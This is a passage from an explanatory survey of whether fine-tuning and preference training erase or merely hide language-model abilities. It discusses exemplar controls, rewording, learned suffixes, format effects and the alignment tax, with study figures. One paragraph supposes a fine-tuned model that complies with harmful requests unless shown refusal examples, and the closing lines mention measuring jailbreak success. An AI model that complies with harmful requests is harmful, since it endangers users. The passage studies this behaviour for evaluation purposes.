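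Munjal and colleagues also tested tuned models on competition problems rewritten so that a memorised solution method no longer works. Kimi-K2 scored 94.2% on the standard problems and 76.3% on the rewritten ones. Both sets required the same answer format, so format alone is unlikely to explain a fall of that size. However, the comparison included no base models, and the rewritten problems may simply be harder for any model. The result casts doubt on how far the standard score reflects general skill, but it is not evidence that tuning reduced that skill.

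The choice of grading program affects this comparison too. Qwen3-14B's score fell by 38 points with one program and 16 with another. On the standard problems, the base version led the tuned one by 10.8 points with one of these programs and 0.8 with the other. A recovery share calculated from a mix of the two programs' scores could therefore be very misleading.

### Exemplars can teach the task

Giving the original model the same exemplars doesn't rule out that the fine-tuned model learned from them, because the original model can't learn what it already knows. If fine-tuning destroyed a simple procedure, such as converting units, and the exemplars demonstrated it, the original model would stay at 78% while the fine-tuned one could rise from 57% to 76%. R would then be 0.90 even though the capability had been lost.

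How likely the exemplars are to have taught the skill depends on what the benchmark tests. Eight exemplars can show a procedure that every question uses, but they can't contain thousands of unrelated facts. A large recovery is therefore better evidence of retained ability on a broad knowledge test than on a test of one kind of calculation. The blanked and randomly answered exemplars help in doubtful cases. Another control is to give the full exemplars to a model that never had the skill, perhaps a smaller one from the same family. If its score also jumps, the exemplars are probably teaching the skill.

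A skill that returns after a few worked examples may still differ from one that fine-tuning destroyed completely, because the model might need far less help than a model learning the skill from scratch. The recovery share can't measure this difference because it depends only on the scores, not on how much explanation the model needed in the prompt.

### Exemplars can change what a test measures

A knowledge test should draw out the best answer a model can give, but tests of safety and truthfulness usually measure what it does without being shown how to behave. Suppose fine-tuning makes a model comply with harmful requests, and an evaluator then adds worked examples in which an assistant refuses them. If the model goes back to refusing, R is close to 1. The model can still recognise such requests, but a user who sends one without the examples will get the harmful answer. The zero-shot result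 is therefore what matters for safety, and the recovery only helps to explain it.

Exemplars can bias a model's answers in either direction. Exemplars that answer "I don't know" encourage the model to do the same, which could make it look more honest or less knowledgeable depending on the test. Even ordinary exemplars made Vicuna-7B refuse legal questions more often. Min and colleagues found that random answers in the exemplars hurt performance less when they matched how often each answer occurs in the data, so models probably pick up how common each answer is. In a true-or-false test, exemplars that are mostly true could shift the model's default guess, and the evaluator might mistake this for a change in truthfulness. Balancing the answers and trying several sets of exemplars reduces the risk.

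### Fine-tuning can weaken the use of exemplars

A model may fail to recover because fine-tuning has changed how it responds to exemplars. For example, Min and colleagues tested MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 Large further trained on many tasks with exemplars in the prompt. Random answers in the exemplars lowered its scores by only 0.1 to 0.9 points, less than for the other models. The researchers suggest that this training led it to rely on the simpler features of exemplars, such as the format, and to ignore which answer went with which question. Such a model could benefit from exemplars as a guide to format but would learn little from their content.

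İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving INSTRUCT Models for Free*, looked at how the strength of instruction tuning affects few-shot performance. They took 18 models with public weights and subtracted the base version's weights W_B from the tuned version's W_I to get the total change that tuning had made. They then added back only part of it:

W(λ) = W_B + λ (W_I − W_B)

The model is the base model at λ = 0 and the fully tuned one at λ = 1. The experiment varied λ in steps of one eighth on 21 tasks, all with examples in the prompt. Where a task had several prompts or scoring methods, it used the best result.

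In 9 of the 18 models, the fully tuned version had a lower average score than the base version, so the worked examples had not closed the gap. No model scored best with full tuning, and in 17 models a blend of the base and tuned versions beat both. For Llama-2 70B, the base version scored 64.8, the tuned version 60.9, and a blend with a quarter of the change from tuning 65.9.

Full tuning never came first, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. If all nine settings were equally good and differed only by independent noise, there would still be about a one-in-eight chance that full tuning came first in none of the 18 models. İrsoy and colleagues also picked the best blend on the same tasks they used to report its score, which tends to produce small apparent gains. But a 5-point gain in the average over 21 tasks, like Llama-2 70B's, is probably more than noise.

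The quarter-strength Llama-2 70B improved on the few-shot tasks but lost 16.6 points on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges answers to open-ended requests. At five eighths of full strength, the model kept at least 99% of its AlpacaEval score and still gained 5.9% (about 3.6 points) on the few-shot tasks, recovering nearly all of its deficit. İrsoy and colleagues describe this as a possible trade-off between learning from exemplars and following instructions.

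Their results can't separate that explanation from forgetting, because moving the weights back towards the base model would restore lost knowledge as well as the earlier way of responding to worked examples. Chattiness may have lowered some scores, though several tasks used log-likelihood scoring, which it can't affect directly. The blends are also averages of two finished models, not stages of training, so they don't show when during tuning the few-shot scores fell.

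An evaluator can separately test whether the fine-tuned model still learns from worked examples, using a task that neither it nor the original model could do without them. The examples might sort made-up words into two groups by an invented rule, so that the models can't rely on anything they learned earlier. If the fine-tuned model picks up the rule as well as the original does, its failure to recover on the benchmark is better evidence that it lost the capability. If it can't pick up the rule, it might have failed to recover on the benchmark even with its knowledge intact.

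## What does asking the same question in another form show?

A fine-tuned model that no longer learns well from exemplars may still answer correctly when an evaluator asks the question in another form. The new form requires the same knowledge but changes something else, such as the wording, the language, the chat template or the stage at which the model gives its answer. The evaluator can also vary the exemplars, start the reply with the original model's words, or ask again for a single letter, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos did with their Greek questions. If the model gets questions right in the new form that it got wrong in the old one, it probably still has the knowledge.

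This inference assumes that the new form is no easier and supplies no part of the answer. That assumption is easy to break by accident. Translating a question about the German word for "hospital" into German may reveal the answer, and a prompt that splits a problem into steps supplies some of the reasoning.

The controls for exemplars apply here too. Testing the original model on both forms shows whether the new form is easier in general. Testing a third model that never had the knowledge shows whether the new form gives away the answer. If the third model scores 27% on the old form, about what guessing would give, and 60% on the new one, a similar rise in the fine-tuned model is little evidence that it retained the knowledge.

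An evaluator who tries twenty wordings should use a separate set of questions to choose the best one, as with exemplar layouts, and should try as many wordings on the original model.

### Which task a prompt brings out

In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024), Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed a reason why the form of a question could matter so much. Their hypothesis, as summarised in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2024), is that a model first infers from the prompt which task it faces, then applies the ability that fits. On this account, fine-tuning biases the first step towards tasks that resemble the fine-tuning data, so an older ability can go unused without being lost. Kotha's group tested this with small models on synthetic data.

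Sun and colleagues write the two steps as a sum:

P(r | i) = Σₙ p(r | cₙ) × p(cₙ | i)

Here i is the instruction, r is the correct reasoning and each cₙ is one of the model's abilities. Suppose a model applies the right ability to 95% of prompts, succeeds on 80% of those and fails on all other prompts, so it scores 76%. If fine-tuning reduces the 95% to 60%, the score falls to 48%, even though the model still succeeds on 80% of the prompts where it applies the right ability. Rewording the prompts so that the model applies that ability to 90% of them would bring the score back up to 72%.

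Some errors look very much like a wrong choice of task. One of Sun and colleagues' models was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and then to sort Yahoo questions by topic. When they gave it a pair of sentences again, it replied with a topic, "Health and Wellness". *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* describes a model that gave a carbohydrate value for "Hello, world!" after it was tuned to estimate the nutritional content of meals.

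If the hypothesis is right, scores should fall less on prompts that look unlike the fine-tuning data. An evaluator can test this by translating the benchmark into a language that fine-tuning didn't use. In an invented example, fine-tuning on English text lowers a model's English score from 78% to 57% but its French score only from 66% to 65%. The original model found the French version harder, so the smaller drop in French can't be due to an easier test. The model must have kept most of the knowledge it used to answer in French. It could still have lost facts that it could only recall in English, since the original model scored 12 points lower in French.

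### A partial explanation and a meaningless suffix

Sun and colleagues looked for hidden abilities in larger models. They trained five models, from Qwen2-0.5B to Llama 2 13B, on a sequence of 15 classification tasks with 1,000 examples each. Every example included an explanation generated by Llama 3.1 70B. By the end, accuracy on the earlier tasks had fallen from its best level by an average of 12 points in Qwen2-7B, 30 in Mistral-7B and 53 in Qwen2-0.5B.

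In the first test, the researchers started the model's reply with part of a correct explanation and let the model continue. Accuracy rose as they supplied more of the explanation. The table shows how much each model needed before it steadily returned to its old level on MNLI and RTE, two tests of whether one sentence follows from another. For the last column, GPT-4o separately judged whether explanations cut to that length already contained enough information to give the answer.

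| Model | Share of explanation needed | Explanations of that length that give away the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 40% | 24.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B | 60% | 70% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 80% | not measured |

For Mistral-7B, then, most of the explanations that restored its accuracy contained the answer. The evidence is better when models are given just the first 20% of the explanation. Only 4.5% of these openings revealed the answer, and the 7B and 13B models had already recovered part of their loss. But the check for revealed answers is still too lenient, because MNLI has three possible answers, and an opening that rules out one would pass while raising a guesser's accuracy from 33% to 50%.

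Sun and colleagues recognised that their first test couldn't separate retained ability from borrowed answers, so they ran another. For each task, they took 100 questions that a model had answered correctly before the later training and now got wrong. They then used an automated search to find a suffix for each question's instruction that would make a correct reply more likely. The suffixes were strings of punctuation and stray words with no apparent bearing on the question. With them, the models answered more than 90% of the questions correctly. Mistral-7B correctly answered all of its MNLI questions and about 95% of its questions from QQP, a task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing.

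This is stronger evidence in one respect, because a partial explanation can give the model information about the question, while a reader would learn nothing from the suffix. Any reasoning in the reply therefore has to come from the model.

But the search used the correct answer. One version looked for suffixes that made the model state the answer outright, and two others looked for suffixes that made it begin a correct explanation. Each question got its own suffix, so the suffix could work as a coded instruction to say "yes" or "no". On a test with two options, any suffix that flips a wrong answer counts as a recovery. The obvious control is to search for suffixes that produce a wrong answer. If that search succeeds just as often, the 90% mostly measures how easily a suffix can steer the model. Sun and colleagues don't report this control.

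The suffix brought the model's answers back, but Sun and colleagues' comparison of its explanations gives little sign that it restored the old way of reaching them. They measured how closely the wording of each explanation matched what the model wrote before it forgot, on a scale where 1 means identical. On MNLI, the forgetting model's explanations scored 0.28 without the suffix and 0.29 with it. The score was 0.44 after training that mixed in examples of the old tasks, and 0.66 for a paraphrase of the original explanation. They also note that with the suffix the model still tended to write words related to the newest task.

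A better version of the test would find one suffix using half of the forgotten questions and try it on the other half. The suffix can't encode the answers to questions that weren't used to find it. It could still shift the model's default answer, so the test questions would need a balanced mix of correct answers.

### Reading what the model no longer writes

Two later studies test the same idea in settings where the researchers know exactly what the model learned. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial grammar in which each symbol can expand into several interchangeable pairs of lower-level symbols. They then fine-tuned the models on sequences that left out half of these expansions but contained nothing that contradicted them.

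The deleted expansions soon fell from half of the models' output to nearly zero. Luo and colleagues then put deleted expansions in the earlier part of a sequence and had the models predict a continuation that followed the surviving rules. To predict it well, a model had to interpret the expansions it no longer produced. The models' performance stayed close to the best possible long after the deleted expansions had vanished from their output, and it declined only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning.

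The researchers found a similar pattern with real languages. They trained a model on passages in English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped writing French well before step 100 of fine-tuning. Until around step 100, it could still use a French passage to predict the English text that followed, but then this ability declined too. The results were similar when they fine-tuned on French instead, and when they used English and Turkish.

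In the artificial grammar, halving the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights, doubled the time the models took to stop producing the deleted expansions but quadrupled the time they took to stop understanding them. Luo and colleagues explain this difference by the direction of the updates. When all the updates push a weight the same way, it moves a distance proportional to ηt, where η is the learning rate and t is the number of steps. Random updates partly cancel, so the weight moves only in proportion to η√t. The time needed to move a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η in the first case and 1/η² in the second. This pattern suggests that the models stop producing the expansions because of consistent updates and stop understanding them because random updates slowly accumulate.

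A successful recovery is therefore evidence only about the model at one point in its training. Fine-tuning on the same data could hide a skill after a short run and destroy it after a long one. Reading a language is also easier than writing it, so a model that still understands French may no longer be able to write good French, even with an ideal prompt.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, changed the answer stage instead. They studied a very simple model that links each fact to one answer from a vocabulary split into two halves. The model first learned facts whose answers came from both halves, then new facts whose answers came only from the second. Its recall of the old facts with first-half answers collapsed, because the new training made every second-half answer more likely. But when they compared only the first-half answers, the model still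 ranked the correct one first for most of these facts. Removing half of the vocabulary makes the question easier, but a model that had lost the facts would still rank the correct answer first only by chance.

As training on the new facts continued, recall of the old ones partly returned without any reminder and then slowly declined again. A larger model trained on invented biographies showed the same collapse, partial recovery and slow decline. An evaluator who tested it only at the low point of the collapse would have reported a much greater loss than one who tested it later.

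### Solving first and formatting afterwards

Benchmarks and software often require an answer in a strict format such as JSON, so the model has to solve the problem and follow the format in the same reply. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured how much this hurts performance. They gave ten instruction-tuned models competition maths (MATH-500), graduate science questions (GPQA), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and writing tasks. The models replied either freely or in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. In a further condition, the model answered freely first, then put its answer into the required format in a second turn.

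The table shows the change in accuracy compared with a free reply, in percentage points, for the six models with public weights, averaged over formats and prompts.

| Model | Science, one turn | Science, two turns | Maths, one turn | Maths, two turns | Logic, one turn | Logic, two turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | −6 | +1 | −7 | +2 | −7 | +1 |
| Qwen3-8B | −5 | +7 | −8 | −1 | −11 | +1 |
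| OLMo 3.1 32B | −2 | +8 | −5 | +3 | +3 | +1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −5 | +4 | −7 | +1 | −4 | +2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | +3 | +4 | −10 | 0 | −6 | +1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −8 | −7 | −6 | +1 | +1 | +5 |

Lee and colleagues compared one turn with two in 72 cases. The second turn significantly raised accuracy in 42 of them and lowered it in two. It helped less with writing, where asking Qwen3-8B for LaTeX lowered its quality score by 13.7 points with one turn and by 6.1 with two turns. The second turn barely changed Nemotron's loss in science.

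Unreadable answers explain only part of the loss. On the maths problems, the average loss was 10.1 points when a fixed program scored the answers, and 6.6 when the scorer was a language model that could read any format. The remaining loss seems to come from the reasoning itself. Structured replies were shorter than free ones 71% of the time, and answers changed from right to wrong most often when the length changed most. Most of the loss remained when examples were added to the prompt, so an evaluator who varied only the examples could have mistaken it for a loss of skill.

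In science, four of the six models scored 4 to 8 points higher with two turns than with a free reply, although removing a burden should at most bring them back to the free-reply level. The second turn may have let the models correct themselves or clarify their answers. The difference could also be partly due to chance, because each model answered each question only once per condition. A free-reply score on 198 science questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and a score that was low by chance would make every other condition look better by comparison. A fairer control would add a second turn to the free condition, asking the model to restate its answer in plain prose.

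Three newer commercial models had almost no such loss. When the prompt asked for a format but the software didn't enforce it, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 1.2 points higher than in its free-form replies, and GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast each averaged 2.5 points higher. The older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points. But when the software blocked every token that would break the XML format, GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points in maths, and it often wrote a placeholder where the answer should have been. An evaluator can't assume that a format will affect two models' scores equally, even if the models come from the same company.

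Lee and colleagues compared formats within finished models, so their results don't show what fine-tuning did. But they help to interpret the study by Munjal's group, which required JSON from tuned models and not from base models. Both studies tested Qwen3-8B. When Lee and colleagues asked it for JSON without enforcing the format, its score on the maths problems fell by about 9 points. In the study by Munjal's group, the tuned version scored 30 points below the base model. The benchmarks and measures differ, but the format request alone probably explains less than half of that 30-point gap.

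### Testing both models with both templates

Base and tuned models normally receive different prompts, so comparing them in their usual formats changes both the model and the template. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, separate the two effects by running each model in both formats. Their "aligned" models have typically had supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation.

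| Model | Prompt | What the run contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Plain text | The base model in its usual format |
| Aligned | Chat template | The aligned model in its usual format |
| Aligned | Plain text | Shows whether the template is what holds the aligned model back |
| Base | Chat template | Shows whether the template alone would change the base model in the same way |

All four runs matter because the effect of tuning can depend on the template. Suppose the base model scores 78% on a benchmark in plain text and 70% with the template, while the tuned model scores 64% and 76%. With each model in its usual format, the tuned model scores 2 points lower. It scores 14 points lower when both use plain text and 6 points higher when both use the template, so no single figure describes the effect of tuning. If the tuned model were instead 10 points behind in both formats, the template could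 not be the reason.

Shapira and colleagues used the design to study how well models predict people's choices. They compared 120 pairs of models on 10,050 decisions from multi-round games such as bargaining over money. They took the probability that each model gave to each possible decision and correlated it with what people did. In each pair, they counted the model with the higher correlation as the better predictor.

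With each model in its usual format, the base models won 213 comparisons and the aligned models 22, a ratio of 9.7 to 1. The ratio was 5.0 to 1 when both received plain text and 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat template. The base models' share of the wins therefore fell from 91% to about 83% or 84%. The usual formats may have helped the base models a little, but the template doesn't explain their advantage. (The shares aren't exactly comparable, since the researchers dropped pairs in which either model gave too little probability to the permitted decisions, and this could remove different pairs from each comparison.)

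The design leaves the answer stage unchanged, because every prompt ended with the beginning of a JSON object for the model to complete. When the researchers replaced this with an unstructured ending, the probability that base models gave to the permitted decisions fell from about 90% to below 10%, so they couldn't use those prompts for a comparison.

The aligned models did better on other kinds of choice, winning 57 to 14 on single-round games and 62 to 28 on choices between lotteries. Shapira and colleagues argue that aligned models would have done worse everywhere if alignment had merely damaged general abilities. They conclude that the models still have the relevant knowledge and that alignment changes which patterns of behaviour the models express.

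The aligned models won 61 to 32 in the first round of bargaining but lost 82 to 4 from the second round onwards. This reversal counts against a general loss of capability, but fine-tuning could still have damaged an ability that only longer games require. Once a game has a history, the aligned models may predict more reasonable behaviour than people show, as Shapira and colleagues believe, or they may have become worse at using a long record of earlier moves. Giving both the aligned and base models a short summary instead of that record would help to separate these explanations.

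## Do supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation cause different losses?

Researchers call a loss of ability during alignment training an alignment tax. Lin and colleagues studied it in 2023 as forgetting caused by training on human feedback. Most of the aligned models that Shapira and colleagues tested had gone through both SFT and preference optimisation, so comparing them with their base models can't show which stage changed them. To find out, an evaluator has to train copies of one starting model with different methods and give them all the same tests.

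### The two losses

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a number called the loss. For SFT, the loss on one example is

L_SFT = −Σⱼ log p_θ(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the example answer, and p_θ is the probability the model gives to each token with its current weights θ. Apart from the minus sign, this is the same sum used in log-likelihood scoring. The loss falls when any token of the example becomes more likely, so the model learns the answer's layout, length and end-of-turn marker as well as its content.

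DPO uses a prompt x with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l (for "winner" and "loser"). For one pair, the loss in Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), *Insights into Alignment*, is

L_DPO = −log σ( β log [p_θ(y_w | x) / p_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [p_θ(y_l | x) / p_ref(y_l | x)] )

The reference model, p_ref, is a frozen copy of the model taken before DPO. Each fraction divides an answer's probability under the model being trained by its probability under p_ref. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model near the reference. At the first step the two models are identical, so both fractions equal 1 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69.

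The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, as some invented figures show.

| Change in log-probability since the start | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Gap | Loss with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Preferred answer becomes more likely | +2 | −10 | 12 | 0.26 |
| Both become less likely | −2 | −14 | 12 | 0.26 |
| Both become equally more likely | +10 | +10 | 0 | 0.69 |

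DPO can therefore reduce its loss while making the preferred answer less likely. Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement (cited in Yuan, 2026, *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*). The lost probability may go to text that resembles neither answer, and a benchmark score could then fall for reasons largely unrelated to what the pairs were meant to teach. The last row also matters because, if both answers in every pair stop neatly at the end of the turn, a model doesn't reduce its loss by becoming generally better at stopping.

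At the very start of training, the two losses can nevertheless push a model in the same direction. Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, prove this for a model choosing among a fixed set of actions, when the preferred action comes from an expert and the rejected one from the model itself. Let q be the expert's probabilities for the actions. The gradients with respect to the model's scores for those actions (the directions in which the losses rise fastest) are

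SFT: p_ref − q

DPO: (β/2) × (p_ref − q)

With β = 0.1, the first DPO step is an SFT step at a twentieth of the size, provided the rejected answers come from the model being trained. If they come from another source, the two steps may point in different directions from the start. The directions can also diverge once the model has moved away from the reference. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales gradients and so removes much of the difference in size, but there is no reason to expect one learning rate to suit both losses equally well.

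### Starting DPO from a base model

DPO usually follows SFT, so its reference model already answers the question and stops. If DPO starts from a base model instead, the reference model continues text, and the preference pairs have to teach the new model to take turns, put its answer in the expected form and end its reply. They can do so only to the extent that the preferred answers show these behaviours more than the rejected ones do. A model trained by DPO alone may therefore score badly on tests that require generated answers without having lost any knowledge.

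Saeidi and colleagues' results with Mistral-7B fit this account. They tested the models on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 marks out of 10. DPO straight from the base model scored lower than SFT alone, and so did IPO, a variant of DPO. Two other preference methods, CPO and KTO, scored about as well as SFT. CPO adds the SFT loss to its preference loss, which may explain its result. KTO has no such term, but it trains on single answers labelled desirable or undesirable instead of comparing two answers to one prompt.

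The order was different on MMLU, where SFT alone scored 60.92%.

| Preference method | From the base model | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.14% | 59.88% |
| IPO | 62.44% | 59.87% |
| KTO | 62.31% | 59.53% |
| CPO | 62.61% | 59.14% |

The models that skipped SFT scored about 3 points higher. SFT may have removed some knowledge that preference training preserves, but the two kinds of training also used different data. SFT used UltraChat, a set of 200,000 conversations generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the preference methods used UltraFeedback, which has 63,000 pairs. The 3 points could come from the conversations, the amount of training or the loss function. The four rows are also not independent evidence, because every model in the right-hand column started from the same SFT model and would have inherited any weakness it had.

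The comparison also has no score for the untouched Mistral. It shows that DPO alone did better than SFT alone, but not whether DPO preserved the original score, raised it, or lowered it less than SFT did.

Saeidi and colleagues repeated the experiment with a Mistral model that already had instruction tuning. Because this model could already hold a conversation, DPO's disadvantage on MT-Bench disappeared, with DPO scoring 7.51 and SFT 7.47. On MMLU the two were within a point of each other. DPO was 19 points ahead on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, but 4 points behind on GSM8K (33.6% against 37.7%). DPO would therefore appear to cause less loss than SFT if judged only by MMLU from the base model, but more if judged only by GSM8K from the tuned model.

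### Four copies of one model

A more complete comparison has four arms: the starting model, SFT alone, DPO alone, and SFT followed by DPO. With A for accuracy, the interaction between the stages is

I = (A_SFT+DPO − A_SFT) − (A_DPO − A_start)

The interaction I is the effect of DPO after SFT minus its effect without SFT. If I is zero, the effects of the two stages add up. If I is negative on a benchmark that both stages damage, the two together do more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

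In *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to turn word problems about a series of decisions, such as how much stock to order each month, into mathematics and code. Their benchmark has 132 textbook problems with numerical answers, and each problem counts equally here.

| | Without DPO | With DPO | Effect of DPO |
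|---|---|---|---|
| Without SFT | 9.1% | 18.9% | +9.8 points |
| With SFT | 34.1% | 40.2% | +6.1 points |

DPO added 6.1 points after SFT and 9.8 without it, an interaction of −3.7 points, perhaps because the two stages taught some of the same things. But that is a difference of only about five problems. If we treat the four scores as independent, the standard error of the interaction is about 7 points, and comparing the models problem by problem is unlikely to reduce it enough to make −3.7 significant. The benefit of SFT is much clearer, at 25 points without DPO and 21 with it.

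These gains are on the task the training targeted, so they can't show whether either method made the models worse at other tasks. To measure losses, an evaluator would run the same four models on benchmarks the training did not target. The "base" model in this study was already instruction-tuned, which makes DPO alone easier than it would be for a model that had only learned to predict text.

A large interaction may come entirely from the form of the answers. Chen and Yuille trained small models to use software tools, using an expert's recorded choices as examples. Their method starts with SFT, then repeatedly samples the model's own wrong actions and trains the model to prefer the expert's, keeping an SFT term in the loss. The figures are averages over three seeds for Qwen3.5-2B on StableToolBench, a tool-use test.

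| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 45.2% |
| SFT, with each example rewritten in several formats | 83.4% |
| Full method without the initial SFT stage | 0.0% |
| Full method without the SFT term in the later loss | 72.5% |
| Full method | 90.9% |

Without the initial SFT stage, the program that reads the tool calls rejected every output from both Qwen and Gemma3-4B. If we take these runs as the DPO-only arm, the interaction for Qwen is (90.9 − 83.4) − (0.0 − 45.2), or +52.7 points. In the split A = a × p × c, the readable share p is zero, so c can't be calculated. We therefore can't tell from the 0% score whether the model could still choose the right tool.

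The untouched model scored 45.2%, so it could already write readable calls, and training must have removed the habit. Chen and Yuille attribute this to the model's samples drifting away from the required format before the preference signal could act. This explanation seems incomplete, because the method discards samples it can't read and its SFT term keeps rewarding the correct format. Including the SFT loss in later training did not make up for skipping the earlier stage.

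Without the SFT term, one model trained on the preference loss scored 72.5%, compared with 83.4% after SFT, and Gemma's score fell from 72.4% to 62.5%.

Chen and Yuille also tested a larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, on tool-use problems from a benchmark it had not been trained for. On the "Live" part, the starting model scored 56.1%. SFT alone lowered this to 51.5%, but their full method, which includes SFT, reached 57.2%. The scores don't show whether the training after SFT restored an ability or only made the tool calls more readable.

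### When DPO repairs what SFT did

*CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng et al., 2026) reports a case in which both SFT and DPO changed how models answered. The researchers trained two Qwen3 models to reason in Cantonese, in stages that included SFT followed by DPO. Their benchmark average covers multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, Hong Kong and Cantonese, and they also counted the reasoning tokens in replies to eight other prompts.

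| | 8B model: benchmark average | 8B: reasoning tokens | 30B model: benchmark average | 30B: reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 69.5 | 3,743 | 74.4 | 11,535 |
| After SFT | 49.0 | 211 | 61.9 | 1,266 |
| After DPO | 59.2 | 2,652 | 64.2 | 2,580 |

After SFT, 64.5% of the 8B model's replies to a much larger set of prompts contained no reasoning. The researchers had removed the reasoning from a quarter of its training examples so that it could still answer directly. The model learned to open a reasoning block and close it immediately. DPO brought the reasoning back and recovered 10.2 of the 20.5 points lost on the benchmark.

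This is good evidence of suppressed ability because the SFT model wrote all the DPO answers itself, and another model only scored them. The preference pairs could therefore hardly have supplied facts that the 8B model had lost. Training on them could still have improved its reasoning, as well as restoring the old habit.

After SFT, the 30B model did reason, but it reached the length limit on 24.9% of the benchmark questions, usually because it kept expressing doubt about an answer it had already reached and then repeating it. DPO halved that share. Nearly all of the model's gain from DPO was on MMLU, where its score rose by 15.9 points as the share of replies reaching the limit fell from 33.7% to 7.9%.

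DPO also introduced a new format problem. The benchmark asks for only the letter of the answer, and 99% of replies were a bare letter before SFT. That share fell to 70% after SFT and 10% after DPO. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to their choice of pairs, in which the preferred answer was always longer than the rejected one and following instructions was not rewarded. Training with the same DPO loss on pairs that favoured short answers would have made replies shorter instead.

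They conclude that the scores after DPO are too low by an unknown amount. On questions about Hong Kong law, the 30B model's accuracy fell from 89.3% to 77.4%, a loss of ten questions, and 29 of its 84 replies did not begin with a letter. The model got 19 questions wrong after DPO, so the scorer must have marked at least ten of those 29 replies correct. The format of the replies could explain the whole fall, but the count of 29 doesn't prove that it does.

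Because DPO always came after SFT, the results can't show how it would have affected the models without SFT. Part of its benefit came from repairing damage that SFT had caused.

### Damage that depends on the task

Yuan measured how preference training affects a model that has already had SFT, using more seeds than most studies do. The model was Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned on 862 examples about company filings. Yuan then trained it with LoRA for 180 steps on 549 preference pairs. About two thirds of the pairs favoured a detailed written answer over a shortened version without figures and dates, and the rest favoured the right software tool over a wrong one. The loss was a form of DPO that averages log-probabilities over each answer's tokens, plus half the SFT loss on the preferred answer.

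Yuan evaluated eight runs with different seeds on three tests of 160 questions each, and wrote down the analysis plan before running six of the eight runs. The plan used equivalence testing. With an ordinary significance test, a small experiment may miss a real loss, so finding no significant difference doesn't show that the ability survived. In an equivalence test, the researcher chooses the largest acceptable difference, here 5 points, and claims that the ability survived only if the whole 90% interval lies within it. Yuan required this of two intervals, one across seeds and one across questions.

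| Task | Before | After | Change | Interval across seeds | Interval across questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract three details from a filing | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 | −1.80 to +0.86 |
| Write a tool call | 98.75% | 95.23% | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 |
| Reply with one of five category labels | 93.75% | 63.59% | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 |

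Only extraction passed. Tool calling narrowly failed because its interval across questions extends below −5. The labelling score fell in every run, by between 17 and 45 points, so a single seed would have given a poor estimate of the loss.

Some of the labelling loss came from the model inventing labels, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2, that matched the style of the five permitted labels but were not among them. At the end of training, 10.6% of replies had no valid label and 25.8% had a valid label that was wrong. Even if every reply without a valid label were counted as correct, accuracy would have been only 74.2%, almost 20 points below the start. The remaining drop could be lost skill, or it could be a shift towards giving one label by default, like GPT-4's changed default on prime numbers. Counting how often each label appears before and after training would help to distinguish the two.

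Invalid labels peaked at 19.6% partway through training and then became less common, while wrong labels kept increasing. An evaluator who tested only at the peak would have thought format was nearly twice as important a cause of failure as it was at the end.

Extraction nearly produced a false alarm at the same point. Accuracy was 61.6% when the scorer required an exact match, but 98.8% once it accepted "Item 1" and "1" as the same section.

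At least 96% of the growth in the gap between preferred and rejected answers came from the rejected ones becoming less likely, but Yuan cautions that this doesn't show that making them less likely caused the damage. The preference loss on both answers and the SFT term were changing the weights at the same time, and no run left out the SFT term. Performance may have fallen most on the tasks whose answers looked least like the preferred prose, but three tasks are too few to separate this from differences in difficulty or in how familiar the companies were.

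The study has no SFT-only arm either. The preferred prose answers were about 200 words long, so further SFT on them could also have made a model less likely to reply with a single label. Training another copy for 180 steps with only the SFT term would show how much of the 30 points is due to the preference loss.

### Holding everything else equal

In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six training objectives, including SFT and DPO, on five instruction-tuned models, and tried to keep everything else the same. Each run used the same LoRA settings and learning rate, and stopped after a fixed number of tokens, from 25,000 to 800,000. The runs covered mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity. The researchers were mainly interested in safety, so they also measured how often jailbreak prompts succeeded.

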